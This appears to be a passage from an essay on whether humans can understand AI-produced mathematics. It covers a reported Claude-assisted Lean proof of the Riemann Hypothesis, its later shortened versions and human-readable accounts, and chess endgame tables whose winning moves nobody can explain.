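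Mathematicians and AI systems have started to fill in that part. Two days after the release, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). By its own account, the guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation but left out the key arithmetic bound. Both of these shorter accounts therefore leave out the hardest part. Liu's version, finished around the end of November, is a complete written proof of about 700 pages. It relies on the existing literature and doesn't refer to the Lean code.

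Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is right that hardly anyone could read the code Alpöge released, but its title makes the problem sound more permanent than it is. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture on the proof on December 1. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, predicted in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the journey to "rigorous human understanding" would be long and arduous.

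We can infer very little about a ceiling from two weeks of difficulty, since students often need years to learn a single branch of mathematics. It is also unclear how much of the 700 pages any one person understands.

The proof may also have been an easier test of human comprehension than it looks. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person could. If that is right, Claude mostly combined ideas that people had already invented and taught each other. This fits the optimists' view that greater minds mainly have more speed and memory. A proof built on concepts that no human had formed would be a harder test, and mathematicians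 don't yet have one.

### What the shorter proof shows

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 1/150 as many as the original. The widely reported figure of 76,000 lines includes only the new version's code. Comparing it with the original's total line count, which includes lines that aren't code, overstates the reduction as more than 220-fold.

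Sernau's team made the proof much shorter by reorganizing and rewriting it. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers had tried deleting everything the final theorems didn't use, but this would have saved only about 8%, and they never got the trimmed version to compile. The final argument took up 6.6% of the original, and the rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean.

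The length of the first proof was therefore a very poor guide to how much there is to understand. A correct proof sets only an upper limit on how many lines a theorem needs, and the shortest proof may be far shorter. The factor of 150 is also partly due to the original being needlessly long. Landymore reports that Alpöge admitted making it long on purpose because he finds big numbers funny. Alpöge had said it would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out, but later called this a joke and put the real figure at 60,000.

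Even so, the difference matters to a human reader. Someone who could absorb five pages a day would need about 33 years to read 60,000 pages, but only 140 days to read Liu's 700. At least some of what made the original incomprehensible was its length rather than any idea that humans couldn't understand.

Shorter proofs aren't always easier to understand, though. Sernau's team also released an edition for human readers, which has about 300,000 lines of code, roughly four times as many as the compact one. Liu's 700 pages also depend on decades of earlier work, so a new student would have to learn a great deal before starting them. The shorter proof has fewer steps, but following them doesn't necessarily require fewer layers of concepts.

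### Winning moves with no known reason

People have struggled for much longer to explain some machine discoveries. The best examples come from chess endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left.

A simpler game shows how such a table works. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one, two or three counters can take them all and win. A player facing four must leave one, two or three, and so loses. We could keep working backward from the end of the game to fill in a table for every pile up to 1,000 counters, which would show how to win but not why those moves work.

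The simple explanation for this table is that a player should always leave a multiple of four, because whatever number the opponent takes, the player can then take enough to make the total for the two turns four. Someone who understands this no longer needs the table and can work out what to do if the rules allow a player to take up to four counters instead.

Programmers build chess tables in much the same way, by starting from every checkmate and working backward. The tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion. In one of these positions, the stronger side can force checkmate, but it takes 549 moves against the best defense. Strong players can check that each move leads to the next position in the table, but nobody has found a set of ideas that explains the whole sequence.

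People have learned from simpler tables. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played a king and queen against a computer that used a table to defend with a king and rook. The table showed that he could win within 31 moves, but he failed to win in 50. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again and won on the 50th move, though he still played less efficiently than the table.

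The 549-move win could be hard to understand because players haven't discovered the concepts that would help explain it, which build on other concepts. A good teacher could then introduce them in stages. The win could instead be hard to understand because it is so long. Each part would make sense, but there would be too many for anyone to remember without notes.

There might also be no simpler reason why a move wins. The table as a whole has a short description, since a small program containing the rules of chess can generate it. But like a program for the digits of π, it generates each answer without giving a short explanation of why that answer is correct. If the only way to see that a move wins is to examine millions of positions, a greater mind would have the advantage of speed and memory, but it would have no explanation to teach us.

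The same is true of some moves by chess programs, which may be best only because of what happens in a huge number of variations. If each side has three reasonable choices every turn, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible lines of play over the next ten moves by each player. A person can follow any one of these lines and see why it works, but if no pattern connects them, the full reason for the move is all the lines together. AlphaZero's bishop detour is different, because the weakness around Black's king explains many lines at once.

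Researchers can look for signs that a simpler reason exists. They could train a network far smaller than an endgame table and see whether it finds the winning moves without searching ahead. If it succeeded in nearly every position, including ones it hadn't trained on, that would show it had learned regularities in the endings. The researchers could then extract these, as Schut and colleagues did, and teach them to grandmasters and other networks. If the networks learned a concept quickly while grandmasters kept failing, even with written notes, years of practice and many kinds of teaching, that would be much better evidence of a human ceiling than a 549-move win that nobody can explain.
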